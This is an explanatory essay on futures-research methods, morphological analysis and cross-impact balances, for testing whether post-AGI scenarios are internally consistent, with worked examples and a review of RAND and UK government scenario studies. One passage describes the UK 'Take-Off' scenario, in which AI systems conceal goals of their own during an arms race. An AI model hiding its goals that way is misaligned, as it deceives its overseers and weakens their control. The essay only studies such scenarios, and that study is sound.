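# Testing the consistency of post-AGI futures with morphological analysis and cross-impact balances

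## Post-AGI futures as combinations of variables

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. A post-AGI future is a course the world might take once such systems exist. Nobody can observe one yet, so researchers describe these futures by combining assumptions about uncertain factors, such as how quickly AI improves, whether its developers can control it, and whether countries race or hold back. Each factor is a *variable* with a few mutually exclusive *states*, such as fast or slow improvement. A *scenario* combines one state from every variable, and the *scenario space* is the set of all possible scenarios.

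Some scenarios are inconsistent because one part rules out another. Futures researchers have two formal methods for finding consistent ones. Morphological analysis removes combinations whose parts contradict one another, and cross-impact balances searches for combinations whose parts sustain one another. Both methods are relevant to the dispute over whether lasting post-AGI worlds without catastrophe are rare or whether few people have looked for them.

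### AGI, takeoff, alignment and competition

Studies define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, defines it as AI capable of any intellectual task a human can perform. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of rivalry between the United States and China by the think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.

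In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the questions explains part of this gap, but part of it is real, because automating labour also requires firms to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. A post-AGI world begins at the first stage, so for a while it might look ordinary to most people.

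*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: minutes to days is fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years (about 19 per cent growth a year) before it first doubles within one year. If modest AI tools double output in four years, and one laboratory then moves from human-level to vastly superhuman systems in a week, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure but fast by Bostrom's. Testing whether a fast takeoff is compatible with working regulation therefore requires choosing a measure first.

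*Alignment* concerns whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An aligned system is not necessarily beneficial, because its developer may intend harm. Scenarios do not always separate these two properties. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a single "security" axis for both whether systems act as intended and how much damage malicious users do with them, so a world where AI systems act exactly as intended but criminals use them to do harm has no clear place on the axis.

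*Competition* means rivalry among the firms that build the most advanced systems and among the countries that want the power those systems give. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly by Perry World House and RAND, predicts that the race will intensify, particularly between the United States and China. Possible states of this variable include an open race, rivalry within agreed limits, and one actor far ahead of the rest.

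Researchers who plan for AI risk call such variables *strategic parameters*, meaning features of the world that determine which interventions are possible, necessary or useful. Some are rigid, such as whether general intelligence brings agency with it. Others are open to policy, such as whether international safety standards exist. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another must take as given. The right variables depend on the decision at hand, so no single list is correct. Scenario planning is central to *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' research programme on the dangers of advanced AI, partly because society would have little time to adapt if transformative systems arrived within a decade.

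### Forecasts, stories and scenario sets

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. In January 2023, for example, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave AGI or transformative AI about a 28 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. People can check in 2030 whether it arrived, and with enough such forecasts they can score the forecasters' accuracy.

A narrative scenario is a story about one path. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It starts with the AI systems of that year and continues through the automation of AI research to very rapid gains. Its authors have since moved their median estimates towards 2030. The story is still useful because readers who doubt it can identify the step they doubt.

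To build a systematic scenario set, an analyst starts with variables instead of a plot, lists the possible states of each, forms every combination, and keeps or discards each combination by a stated rule. A critic can then object to a particular variable, state or rule. Like a story, the set does not by itself show how probable each scenario is.

The word "scenario" covers many kinds of work. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, describes methods ranging from quantitative prediction to explorations of desirable or undesirable futures. The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several.

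### What two axes leave out

A common way to get from many variables to a few scenarios is to pick two variables, give each two extreme values, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

The trouble is arithmetic. If *k* variables have *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ states, the scenario space contains

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

scenarios. A grid built on the first two variables has *n*₁ × *n*₂ cells, and each cell stands for all *n*₃ × … × *n*ₖ scenarios that differ only in the remaining variables. With eight variables of two states each, *N* is 256. Every cell of the four-cell grid then covers 64 scenarios, and the author writes up one of them.

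Pavel and colleagues built a larger grid for AGI. One axis is whether several actors race closely or one actor leads. The other is the geopolitical outcome: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because development halts. Together they give eight scenarios, with titles such as "Cold War 2" and "The AGI Coup".

The grid has no axis for alignment. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, the authors assume that policymakers and developers manage to make AGI reliable. They call this a significant assumption and treat it as independent of their geopolitical ones. Adding alignment as an independent variable with two states would double the grid to 16 scenarios, and adding Bostrom's three takeoff speeds would bring it to 48. Twelve of these are contradictory because they pair a halt before AGI with a takeoff that starts from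 AGI. The grid describes six of the other 36. The authors reverse the alignment assumption only in scenarios where the geopolitics also differs, so the grid doesn't show whether a coalition of democracies leading with misaligned AGI is impossible or was just left out.

The authors also concede that their two axes are "not fully independent". For instance, cheaper training makes it harder for any single actor to dominate. They discuss this interaction within each story, which is sensible for eight stories but would be unworkable for several hundred.

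A longer and more vivid narrative does not solve the problem, and it adds another. According to Sarma and colleagues, sceptics of detailed AGI scenarios object that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. This objection covers two different faults. The first is improbability. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 35 per cent chance. This is true of any detailed story, including whichever one eventually comes true, so it is not a reason to discard a scenario.

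The other fault is contradiction. For example, a story might have one laboratory secretly go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days, while legislators tighten the rules after each advance they observe. Each half is believable alone, but they conflict because the legislators would have nothing to observe until it was over. A reader caught up in the plot may well miss this, and so may the writer, because six variables form 15 pairs and only some of those pairs come up in the same scene.

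### How people make AGI scenarios now

Most of the Sarma review covers forecasting with expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project computing power, and trend extrapolation. It presents scenario planning as a complement to these methods and discusses it briefly in an appendix. The scenarios described there typically distinguish slow takeoff from fast, and the influential recent examples, *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), are each a single narrative.

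The reviewers trace expert disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up current methods will suffice for AGI, whether AGI will spread through the economy quickly or slowly, and whether capabilities will then grow gradually, rapidly, or against persistent bottlenecks. With two, two and three possible answers, these questions give 12 combinations. The reviewers' summary table describes four positions, which they present as idealised types that real experts mix. They also discuss two of the less obvious pairings, such as a rapid takeoff inside laboratories while the wider economy barely changes, but they do not check which of the rest are consistent.

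Much other work examines a few situations in depth. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs, within about a year, of exercises drawn from nine AGI crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The exercises aim to improve preparedness rather than to predict. In the format that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants work out the implications of an acute national crisis that is also a signpost on a path to transformative AI. Such exercises can expose weak plans, and the resulting advice depends heavily on how participants define AGI and how much time they think they have. They were not meant to survey the scenario space, but a few groups have done more to survey it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis for part of its work on five AI scenarios, and so did the UK Government Office for Science.

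Sarma and colleagues name five gaps in current methods:

- Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and nobody reviews them systematically from outside.
- Forecasters cannot calibrate themselves on AGI directly and need nearer milestones with clear answers.
- Capability tests wear out faster than researchers replace them.
- No validated model connects technical capability to change in society.
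- Real-time indicators of a sudden acceleration are missing.

Testing whether the parts of a scenario fit together is not among them. The nearest proposals are for "red teams" that construct scenarios in which a forecast breaks down, and for a shared record of the assumptions behind the leading models. The authors say that their review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its prose under their direction. The review is therefore weak evidence about what nobody has tried, but better evidence about what specialists currently regard as urgent.

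### Few worlds, or few examined

Here, a *non-catastrophic* world is one without human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or the collapse of civilisation. Such a world may still be unequal, unpleasant or badly governed. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that for humanity to realise the benefits of AI, people must keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems, and rival powers must remain stable enough for anyone to build the institutions this requires. They call the two conditions interdependent, which amounts to claiming that only some combinations of states can exist.

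Non-catastrophic worlds could be rare among internally consistent post-AGI worlds, underexplored, or both. Let *C* be the number of internally consistent scenarios in a given scenario space, and *G* the number of those that are non-catastrophic. Rarity is a claim about the ratio *G*/*C*. Underexploration is a claim about how many of the *C* scenarios people have studied and how they chose them.

Published scenarios are a poor sample for estimating *G*/*C*. Pavel and colleagues chose high-impact outcomes over probable ones. The Government Office for Science wanted scenarios that would stretch policymakers, and left out any intervention by the UK government. Only one of its five scenarios, "Take-Off", has AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that scenario, the systems conceal goals of their own and an arms race pushes safety aside. With capability fixed at the top of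 its scale, the extremes of the other five axes form 32 combinations, one of which is "Take-Off". Perhaps most of the other 31 contradict themselves, or perhaps a dozen are coherent and tolerable. The Government Office for Science says that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention, but its five scenarios cannot show how many.

The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962, in a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". It is easy to make a similar mistake here and assume that a kind of world nobody has described cannot exist. The ratio can also mislead because it is a share of combinations, not a probability. Splitting "slow takeoff" into "years" and "decades" adds slow scenarios to the count without making a slow takeoff more likely.

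The two answers call for different actions. If non-catastrophic worlds really are few, each probably depends on several variables being in the right state together, so it makes sense to find those joint conditions and secure them early, even if that requires large sacrifices. If few have been examined, the first step is less demanding, namely to list and test more combinations while avoiding irreversible commitments. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and preserve its leaders' long-term options. This advice suits a government unsure which case it is in.

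The two mistakes also have different consequences. A government that mistakes unexamined worlds for impossible ones may gamble on the only good outcome it can picture, for instance by racing to be the one actor in control. If it instead mistakes impossible worlds for unexamined ones, it keeps looking for alternatives while the conditions for the few possible ones disappear, and it may have little time to look if takeoff is fast.

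## Morphological analysis and the removal of contradictory combinations

In morphological analysis, a small group of experts decides which pairs of states cannot occur together, and a computer deletes every scenario that contains such a pair. The remaining scenarios are the *compatible scenarios*. This method is feasible because the experts judge a few hundred pairs instead of thousands of scenarios.

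### From jet engines to futures studies

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) follows its later uses through some 80 articles, on subjects from engineering design to creative writing. In his *Halley lecture* (1948) at Oxford, Zwicky called the method "an orderly way of looking at things". He wanted an overview of all possible solutions to a large problem before anyone chose which to pursue. He had applied it to jet engines during the Second World War, when, he argued, not even the richest nation could afford to experiment at random. He expected the method to be hardest to use in sociology and statecraft, where prejudice and ideology interfere, but thought it could do the most good there.

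Robert Ayres proposed using the method for scenarios in 1969, according to Seeve's *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (2018). Russell Rhyne did so two years later, under the name "field anomaly relaxation". Zwicky and Rhyne both worked by hand and marked each pair as either possible or impossible. Computer support came in the mid-1990s. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has since used it in projects for rescue services, a defence research agency and an education ministry. He calls judging the pairs *cross-consistency assessment* and sets out its rules in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015).

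### Variables, states and the field

The group first chooses variables that together cover the problem and overlap as little as possible. It then lists the states of each variable. The states should be mutually exclusive, so that no world is in two, and jointly exhaustive, so that every possible world is in one.

Published scenarios often fail the second requirement. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) examines a four-cell grid of digital futures in which one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to a state that actively builds new systems. A socialist command economy does not fit on that axis. Relabelling the ends "capitalism" and "socialism" would not help, because some regimes are neither. Roth and colleagues recommend splitting such a contrast in two: capitalist or not, and socialist or not. AGI scenarios can easily have the same fault. If the states of a competition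 variable are "two countries race" and "one country leads", the field omits a world where dozens of firms in many countries have AGI before anyone has judged it.

Written out as a table, with one column of states for each variable, the result is a *morphological field*.

### Scenarios multiply faster than pairs

The size of the scenario space is a product, whereas the number of pair judgements is a sum. If variable *i* has *n*ᵢ states, the group must judge

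*P* = the sum of *n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ over every pair of variables *i* and *j*.

If each of *k* variables has *n* states, there are *n*ᵏ scenarios and *n*² × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair judgements. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with *k*, while the number of judgements grows only quadratically.

Six variables with four states each give 4⁶ = 4,096 scenarios. The six variables form 15 pairs, and each pair of variables has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of states, so the group makes 15 × 16 = 240 judgements. A seventh variable would quadruple the scenarios to 16,384 but add only 96 judgements.

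Each pair in the six-variable field fixes two variables and leaves the other four free, so excluding one pair deletes 4⁴ = 256 scenarios, a sixteenth of the field. A second exclusion may delete fewer new ones, because some scenarios contain both pairs. The number of scenarios left depends on how many pairs the group excludes and how those exclusions overlap.

### Judging the pairs

A facilitator takes the group through each pair of variables. Following Ritchey, the group first asks whether the two variables constrain each other directly. If they do not, the group keeps every pair of their states and moves on. If they do, the group asks whether each pair of states can coexist. Coexistence has no direction and does not imply causation, so one judgement per pair is enough. The group should also record its reason for each judgement, because someone will ask for it later.

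Ritchey insists on the word "directly" because beginners tend to look for conflicts between every two variables. Suppose a field includes takeoff speed, the length of warning before AGI, and whether an international treaty is in force. A group might associate a fast takeoff with short warning, and short warning with the absence of a treaty, and so exclude the combination of a fast takeoff and a treaty. But a fast takeoff could follow ten years of warning, which is enough time to sign a treaty. The obstacle to a treaty is short warning, which already has its own variable, so also excluding a fast takeoff with a treaty removes possible futures.

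A state can also be eliminated by accident, when it conflicts with every state of another variable. In the RAND grid, for example, the two scenarios that end in a halt before AGI contradict all three of Bostrom's takeoff speeds. If takeoff speed is added to the grid as a variable, 18 of the 24 combinations survive, and none of them contains a halt. This happens only because the takeoff variable is not exhaustive. With a fourth state, "no takeoff", 20 of the 32 combinations survive, including the two with halts. Ritchey's software prevents this error by requiring every state to be compatible with at least one state of each other variable. If a variable has no compatible state, the group must add one, such as "not relevant".

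Once the group has ruled out the contradictory pairs of states, the software lists the scenarios that are left. Anyone can then fix some states and see what is still possible for the other variables. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, shows this with a model of organisational design from the late 1990s, which has seven variables and 186,624 scenarios. Fixing the type of organisation as an official state agency leaves only two leadership cultures. A user can also start from the type of employee and see which types of organisation are possible. With a post-AGI field, one could fix a fast takeoff and see which kinds of regulation remain possible. However, two states that are each compatible with the fixed ones may still exclude each other.

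### Three grounds for exclusion

Ritchey distinguishes exclusions by their grounds, which may be logical, empirical or normative.

A logical exclusion follows from what the words mean, so identifying one requires no knowledge of the subject. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters in the 1990s, for example, the state "only largest cities" in one variable conflicted with a policy of equal shelter quality for everyone in another.

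An empirical exclusion rests on knowledge of how the world works. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, the group ruled out earthquake prevention as a way to reduce earthquake risk. Ritchey adds that this exclusion holds only for the present.

A normative exclusion rejects a combination that is possible but undesirable. Fire chiefs who helped model Swedish preparedness for chemical accidents said that every rescue service could have specialised equipment, but that supplying it without proper training would be bad policy. Other normative exclusions are ethical. Ritchey's group, working for an education ministry, asked for what purposes, if any, a school might acceptably assess its pupils' moral values.

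For a world after AGI, only logically contradictory combinations can be safely excluded. For example, "AGI never arrives" and "AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days" cannot both be true, as long as everyone uses the same definitions.

A historian might exclude the pair "people do almost no paid work" and "ordinary citizens keep their political power", arguing that rulers have mostly shared power with people whose labour and taxes they needed. That may be right, but all the evidence comes from societies in which people did the work, and the scenario supposes that they no longer do. The scenario might also include institutions that no earlier society had, so there is no record of how they perform.

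Empirical exclusions differ in strength. One based on the speed of light is nearly as safe as a logical one. However, Ritchey's examples of empirical grounds also include the present state of technology and limits on resources. These are among the first things AGI might change. A wrong exclusion is also hard to notice, because nobody studies the deleted scenarios.

Normative exclusions are reasonable in design work, where there is no point in keeping a design that nobody wants. In a survey of possible futures, they distort the result without adding any evidence about which worlds could exist. If a group deletes every scenario in which people lose control of AI because such a world is unacceptable, the share of non-catastrophic scenarios among those remaining rises. The share may fall if the group also deletes peaceful worlds under a single ruler because it finds them repugnant.

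Logical contradictions are safe grounds for exclusion, but Ritchey reports that they usually account for only a small portion of the exclusions in a field. A group that accepted no other grounds would probably keep most of its scenarios.

He reports that in most fields between 1 and 10 per cent of the scenarios survive assessment, and his later overview likewise gives a typical reduction of 90 or even 99 per cent. For the field of 4,096 scenarios, that would leave between about 41 and 410. These figures summarise his experience as a practitioner, and many of his projects concerned organisations and policies that the participants knew well. He makes an exception for models of the long-term future, where a large part of the field often remains because nobody can confidently exclude much.

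If a study of post-AGI worlds discarded 99 per cent of its scenarios, the reader should ask on what grounds. Under Ritchey's scheme, the group can label each exclusion as logical, empirical or normative. An analyst could then count the scenarios that survive the logical exclusions alone, and count again after adding the empirical ones. The difference is the number of worlds whose exclusion depends on present experience remaining a good guide. Ritchey also advises groups to keep an open mind about combinations that seem impossible or weird at first, since some turn out to be new ideas. This advice is relevant here because most post-AGI worlds will seem weird to somebody.

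### Graded scores and small sets

A yes-or-no judgement is too crude for a pair that is awkward but not impossible. Ritchey normally marks each pair as a good fit, possible but unlikely or problematic, or impossible. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, instead score each pair from −3 to +3, where −3 means that the two states are very unlikely to occur together, 0 that they have no direct relation, and +3 that one brings about the other. A scenario's score is the average of the scores of all its pairs.

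One of their examples concerns a Finnish electricity retailer. A market with only traditional competitors, few customers switching supplier and slow digitalisation scores +3 on all three pairs. If firms from other industries enter the market while the other two states stay the same, the scores are −3, −3 and +3, and the average falls from +3 to −1.

Averaging lets high-scoring pairs offset a low-scoring one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa regard this as an advantage because a single doubtful judgement no longer eliminates an interesting scenario, but a real contradiction should not be offset. The full version of the electricity example has six variables, so each scenario has 15 pairs, and the hundred best of its 1,728 scenarios have averages between 1.2 and 1.73. A scenario with fourteen pairs at +2 and one at −3 would average 1.67 and rank among them, even if the −3 marked an impossible combination.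 Scoring such pairs as minus infinity, which Seeve and Vilkkumaa offer as an alternative scale, would exclude these scenarios. It seems sensible to reserve that score for logical contradictions and give all other pairs finite scores.

Even after this filtering there may be thousands of scenarios, and planners want about five. In 2017 Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis, commissioned scenarios for 2030. The project used ten variables with four states each, giving 1,048,576 scenarios and 720 pair scores. Software kept the 10,000 scenarios with the highest average scores. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's selection rule selects the fewest scenarios that together include every state of every variable, which takes at least four when each variable has four states. Among sets of equal size, it selects the one whose lowest-scoring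 scenario scores highest. But the client here wanted five scenarios, including some states that the best-scoring combinations did not necessarily contain, so the team chose them by hand from a two-dimensional map that places similar scenarios close together.

Other selection methods maximise the differences between scenarios, which requires a measure of difference. Seeve points out that several of them measure it by subtracting the states' code numbers. If an analyst codes an open race as 1, agreed limits as 2 and a single leader as 3, the race is counted as twice as far from the single leader as from the agreed limits, only because of the order of the list. Checking only whether two scenarios have the same state avoids this problem. The choice of method matters in practice. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* applies a measure of diversity to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios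 of the UN's climate panel and finds that a more varied set was available.

*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to find sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) treats the uncertainties as if they followed a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions and picks scenarios along its main directions.

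None of this helps much in estimating what share of consistent worlds is non-catastrophic. The 10,000 Finnish scenarios were the highest-ranked ones, and the software was set to return that many. It would have returned 10,000 even from a field full of contradictions. A final set of five scenarios covers the range of possibilities, but two good worlds among the five do not imply that 40 per cent of the field is good.

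### Conflicts among three states

Checking states in pairs does not reveal a conflict that arises only when three are combined. Suppose that after AGI a government considers three programmes: an income for everyone who has lost a job, close monitoring of all powerful AI systems, and a large military build-up. Each costs 4 per cent of national output, and the government can spend 10 per cent. It can afford any two programmes, at 8 per cent, but not all three, at 12 per cent. A group that judges only pairs will correctly rule out none of them, so the analysis will keep the impossible scenario that combines all three programmes.

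Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, points out that the usual procedure assumes most inconsistent combinations contain at least one inconsistent pair. His example is a holiday for four friends, with 16,200 combinations and 397 pair judgements. He calls a day trip by plane inconsistent, and that trip contains a single inconsistent pair. He also calls a week or more in an all-inclusive hotel for less than €500 inconsistent, but that trip may not contain an inconsistent pair, because a week in a tent can cost less than €500 and so can one night in the hotel.

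Judging every triple would catch these cases, but it takes a lot of work. The field of six variables with four states each has 20 × 64 = 1,280 triples, compared with 240 pairs. For the Finnish project, Seeve and Vilkkumaa put the number at 7,680 triples, compared with 720 pairs. They suggest asking about triples only for selected variables, and Kempf also proposes a selective test. The group can also merge the variables concerned. For example, three programmes that a government may or may not adopt become one variable with eight states, and the group can strike out the state in which the government adopts all three.

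If a group's pair judgements are all correct, overlooking incompatible triples can only make the number of compatible scenarios too high. The excess might well be greatest among the good worlds, because a tolerable world may need several expensive measures at once, such as careful testing, verified treaties and support for people without work, while a catastrophe may need only one failure. These measures could compete for the same money, experts or political attention even if no two of them conflict.

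### Survival is not stability

A scenario survives when nobody has found a contradiction in it. It may still be very improbable or impossible to reach from the present, and such a world might not last.

In one possible future, laboratories in ten countries have AGI, nobody inspects them, and all of them keep to a voluntary limit on further development. No two of these states contradict each other, and all three could hold on a given day. Whether they still hold a year later depends on what a laboratory would gain by secretly breaking the limit and whether it expects the others to break it too. Cross-consistency assessment cannot represent this information because it records only whether two states can coexist, not whether one tends to undermine the other.

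Zwicky considered this a strength. In his lecture he praised Michael Faraday for studying how coexisting aspects of nature are related instead of following chains of cause and effect. The omission does little harm for jet engines, whose parts do not change their design in response to one another, but governments and firms do respond to one another. After choosing its five scenarios, the Finnish team accounted for time by writing a three-phase timeline of events for each. That is feasible for five scenarios but not for the 410 that might survive in a field of 4,096. If all the exclusions are sound, the number of survivors is an upper limit on the number of lasting worlds in the field, and the true number could be far smaller.

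## Cross-impact balances and the search for self-sustaining combinations

To judge whether a combination would last, an analyst needs to know which of its parts support or undermine one another. Cross-impact methods collect these judgements one pair of developments at a time. The earliest versions used probabilities, but cross-impact balances (CIB) uses scores. It keeps a scenario only if every state in it has at least as much support as each of its alternatives.

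### From a card game to impact scores

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966 and first used it in a card game. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away many thousands of copies of the game for its hundredth anniversary. Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they raised or lowered the chances of other events by the amounts shown on the back of the card.

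In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, turned the game into a computer program. It took the events in random order, determined by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events using coefficients from −10 to +10. It played the whole game many times, and the share of plays in which an event happened became its new probability. In later versions, experts estimated conditional probabilities directly. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, making greater government intervention in innovation certain raises the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20 to 29 per cent.

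Conditional probabilities are hard to supply because they constrain one another. Suppose an expert gives one event a 50 per cent chance and another 60 per cent. In 100 imagined futures, the two must coincide at least 10 times and at most 50, so the chance of the first event given the second must lie between 10/60 (0.17) and 50/60 (0.83). An expert who adds that the second event rules out the first contradicts those estimates. The work is also tedious, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Ten events require 90 conditional judgements, and forty require 1,560.

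*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) reports that critics also objected to basing complex calculations on expert opinion at all. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed CIB in 2001 for a German study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. He kept the pairwise judgements but dropped the probabilities.

Weimer-Jehle did not want to rely on intuition either. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), he points out that ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, about half of which matter in an average study. Someone composing a scenario by hand would have to weigh some 45 influences at once, and with three states per factor there are 59,049 possible scenarios.

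### The cross-impact matrix

CIB starts from the same kind of field as morphological analysis, with variables (called descriptors in CIB) and their states. For each pair of states from different variables, experts judge whether the first directly promotes or hinders the second. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no direct influence) to +3 (strongly promotes). These scores, called *cross-impact judgements*, together form the *cross-impact matrix*.

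Cross-impact judgements, unlike those in morphological analysis, have a direction. A serious accident may promote strict regulation while strict regulation hinders accidents, so each pair of variables needs two sets of scores. The field of six variables with four states each needed 240 judgements in morphological analysis and needs 480 here, although many will be zero.

A *judgement group* is a row of scores showing how one state of one variable affects each state of another. By convention the scores sum to zero, because whatever promotes one state makes its alternatives less likely. If an expert writes 3, 1, −1, the analyst can subtract the average, 1, from each score to get 2, 0, −2. The calculation does not require this adjustment, but Weimer-Jehle recommends it because it makes the scores more logically consistent.

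### The consistency inequality

Let *z* be a scenario and *z*ᵢ the state it gives to variable *i*. Write *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) for the score that state *k* of variable *i* gives to state *l* of variable *j*. The scenario is consistent if

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

for every variable *j* and every state *l* of that variable. The left side adds up the scores that the rest of the scenario gives to *j*'s present state, and the right side does the same for an alternative. In a consistent scenario, then, no variable has an alternative state that outscores its present one. The sums for all the states of one variable make up its *impact balance*.

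If each variable were a player and the sums were its payoffs, a consistent scenario would be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. As in game theory, there may be several equilibria, and some may be much worse for everyone than others. Because the inequality tests only whether a world would sustain itself, a terrible world can satisfy it.

Adding pairwise scores can represent many conditions that work only jointly. Suppose a treaty holds only if inspectors have access *and* the parties can punish cheating. Let each condition that is met give +1 to "holds" and −1 to "fails", and let each missing condition give −2 to "holds" and +2 to "fails". With both conditions met, "holds" scores higher, 2 to −2. With one missing, "fails" scores higher, 1 to −1. Weimer-Jehle uses this construction in a proof that CIB can represent any system with finitely many states,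 although some rules, such as "exactly one of the two", need auxiliary variables.

Summing scores can let several mild promoting scores outweigh a contradiction, and the averages that Seeve and Vilkkumaa use have the same drawback. The analyst should therefore exclude logical contradictions first, or give them scores far below −3, which the method permits.

### Five acquaintances

In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people are forming an opinion on a public question. Each agrees (+), is indifferent (0) or disagrees (−), so there are 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. The table gives all the influences among them. The three numbers are the scores for the influenced person agreeing, being indifferent and disagreeing.

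| Influence | If the first person agrees | If the first person disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Tom on Max | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Nancy on Max | +2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Ray on Helen | +2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Helen on Tom | +3, 0, −3 | −3, 0, +3 |
| Helen on Nancy | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Helen on Ray | +2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Max on Tom | +2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Max on Nancy | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 |
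| Max on Ray | −3, 0, +3 | +3, 0, −3 |

Someone who is indifferent influences nobody, except that Ray's scores are −1, +2, −1 if Max is indifferent. Ray likes to contradict Max, and has nothing to contradict when Max has no opinion.

In one scenario, Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Only Helen and Max influence Tom. Helen's agreement contributes +3, 0, −3 and Max's disagreement contributes −2, 0, +2, so Tom's impact balance is +1, 0, −1. Agreement scores highest, but Tom is indifferent, so the scenario is inconsistent. Nancy's balance is also +1, 0, −1, but she disagrees. The other three hold the positions that score highest in their balances.

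An obvious repair is to move Tom and Nancy to their highest-scoring states. That changes the pressure on everyone they influence, so the analyst recalculates all the balances and repeats the step. This procedure is called *succession*, and here it takes five steps.

| Step | Tom | Nancy | Ray | Helen | Max | Who changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | − | + | + | − | Tom and Nancy, following Helen |
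| 1 | + | + | + | + | − | Max, following Tom and Nancy |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | Ray, contradicting Max |
| 3 | + | + | − | + | + | Helen, following Ray |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | Tom, following Helen |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | Nobody |

Only two of the 243 scenarios are consistent, the one in the last line and one in which all five people are indifferent. Tom and Ray agree in both, although neither influences the other directly. A group judging pairs for contradictions would have found no reason to connect Tom's opinion with Ray's.

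### How firmly a scenario holds

A variable's *consistency value* is the score of its present state minus the best score among the alternatives. A scenario's value is the lowest among its variables, and the scenario is inconsistent if that value is negative. The starting scenario has a value of −2, which is Nancy's value. The scenario at the end of the path has a value of 1. Universal indifference has a value of 0, so it is consistent only because ties are allowed.

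Because of those ties, a change by Tom alone can shift the whole group. If he moves from indifference to agreement, Max follows him. Nancy then follows Max, while Ray contradicts Max and Helen follows Ray. Finally, Tom follows Helen into disagreement, abandoning the view that started the changes, and the group ends up in the other consistent scenario.

The *total impact score* adds up the scores of all five present states. It is 10 for the scenario at the end of the path and 2 for universal indifference. Universal agreement, at step 2, scores 12, even though it is inconsistent. Everyone else's agreement has so much support that the total hides Ray's wish to contradict Max. The consistency inequality tests each variable separately, so it reveals the conflict.

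The *basin weight* of a consistent scenario is the number of scenarios, including itself, from which succession leads to it. Of the 243 scenarios here, 242 lead to the one in which Nancy and Max agree and the others disagree. The remaining scenario, universal indifference, leads only to itself. Listing the two consistent scenarios would not show this difference. Basin weights are not probabilities, because they count every starting point equally, however unlikely it is.

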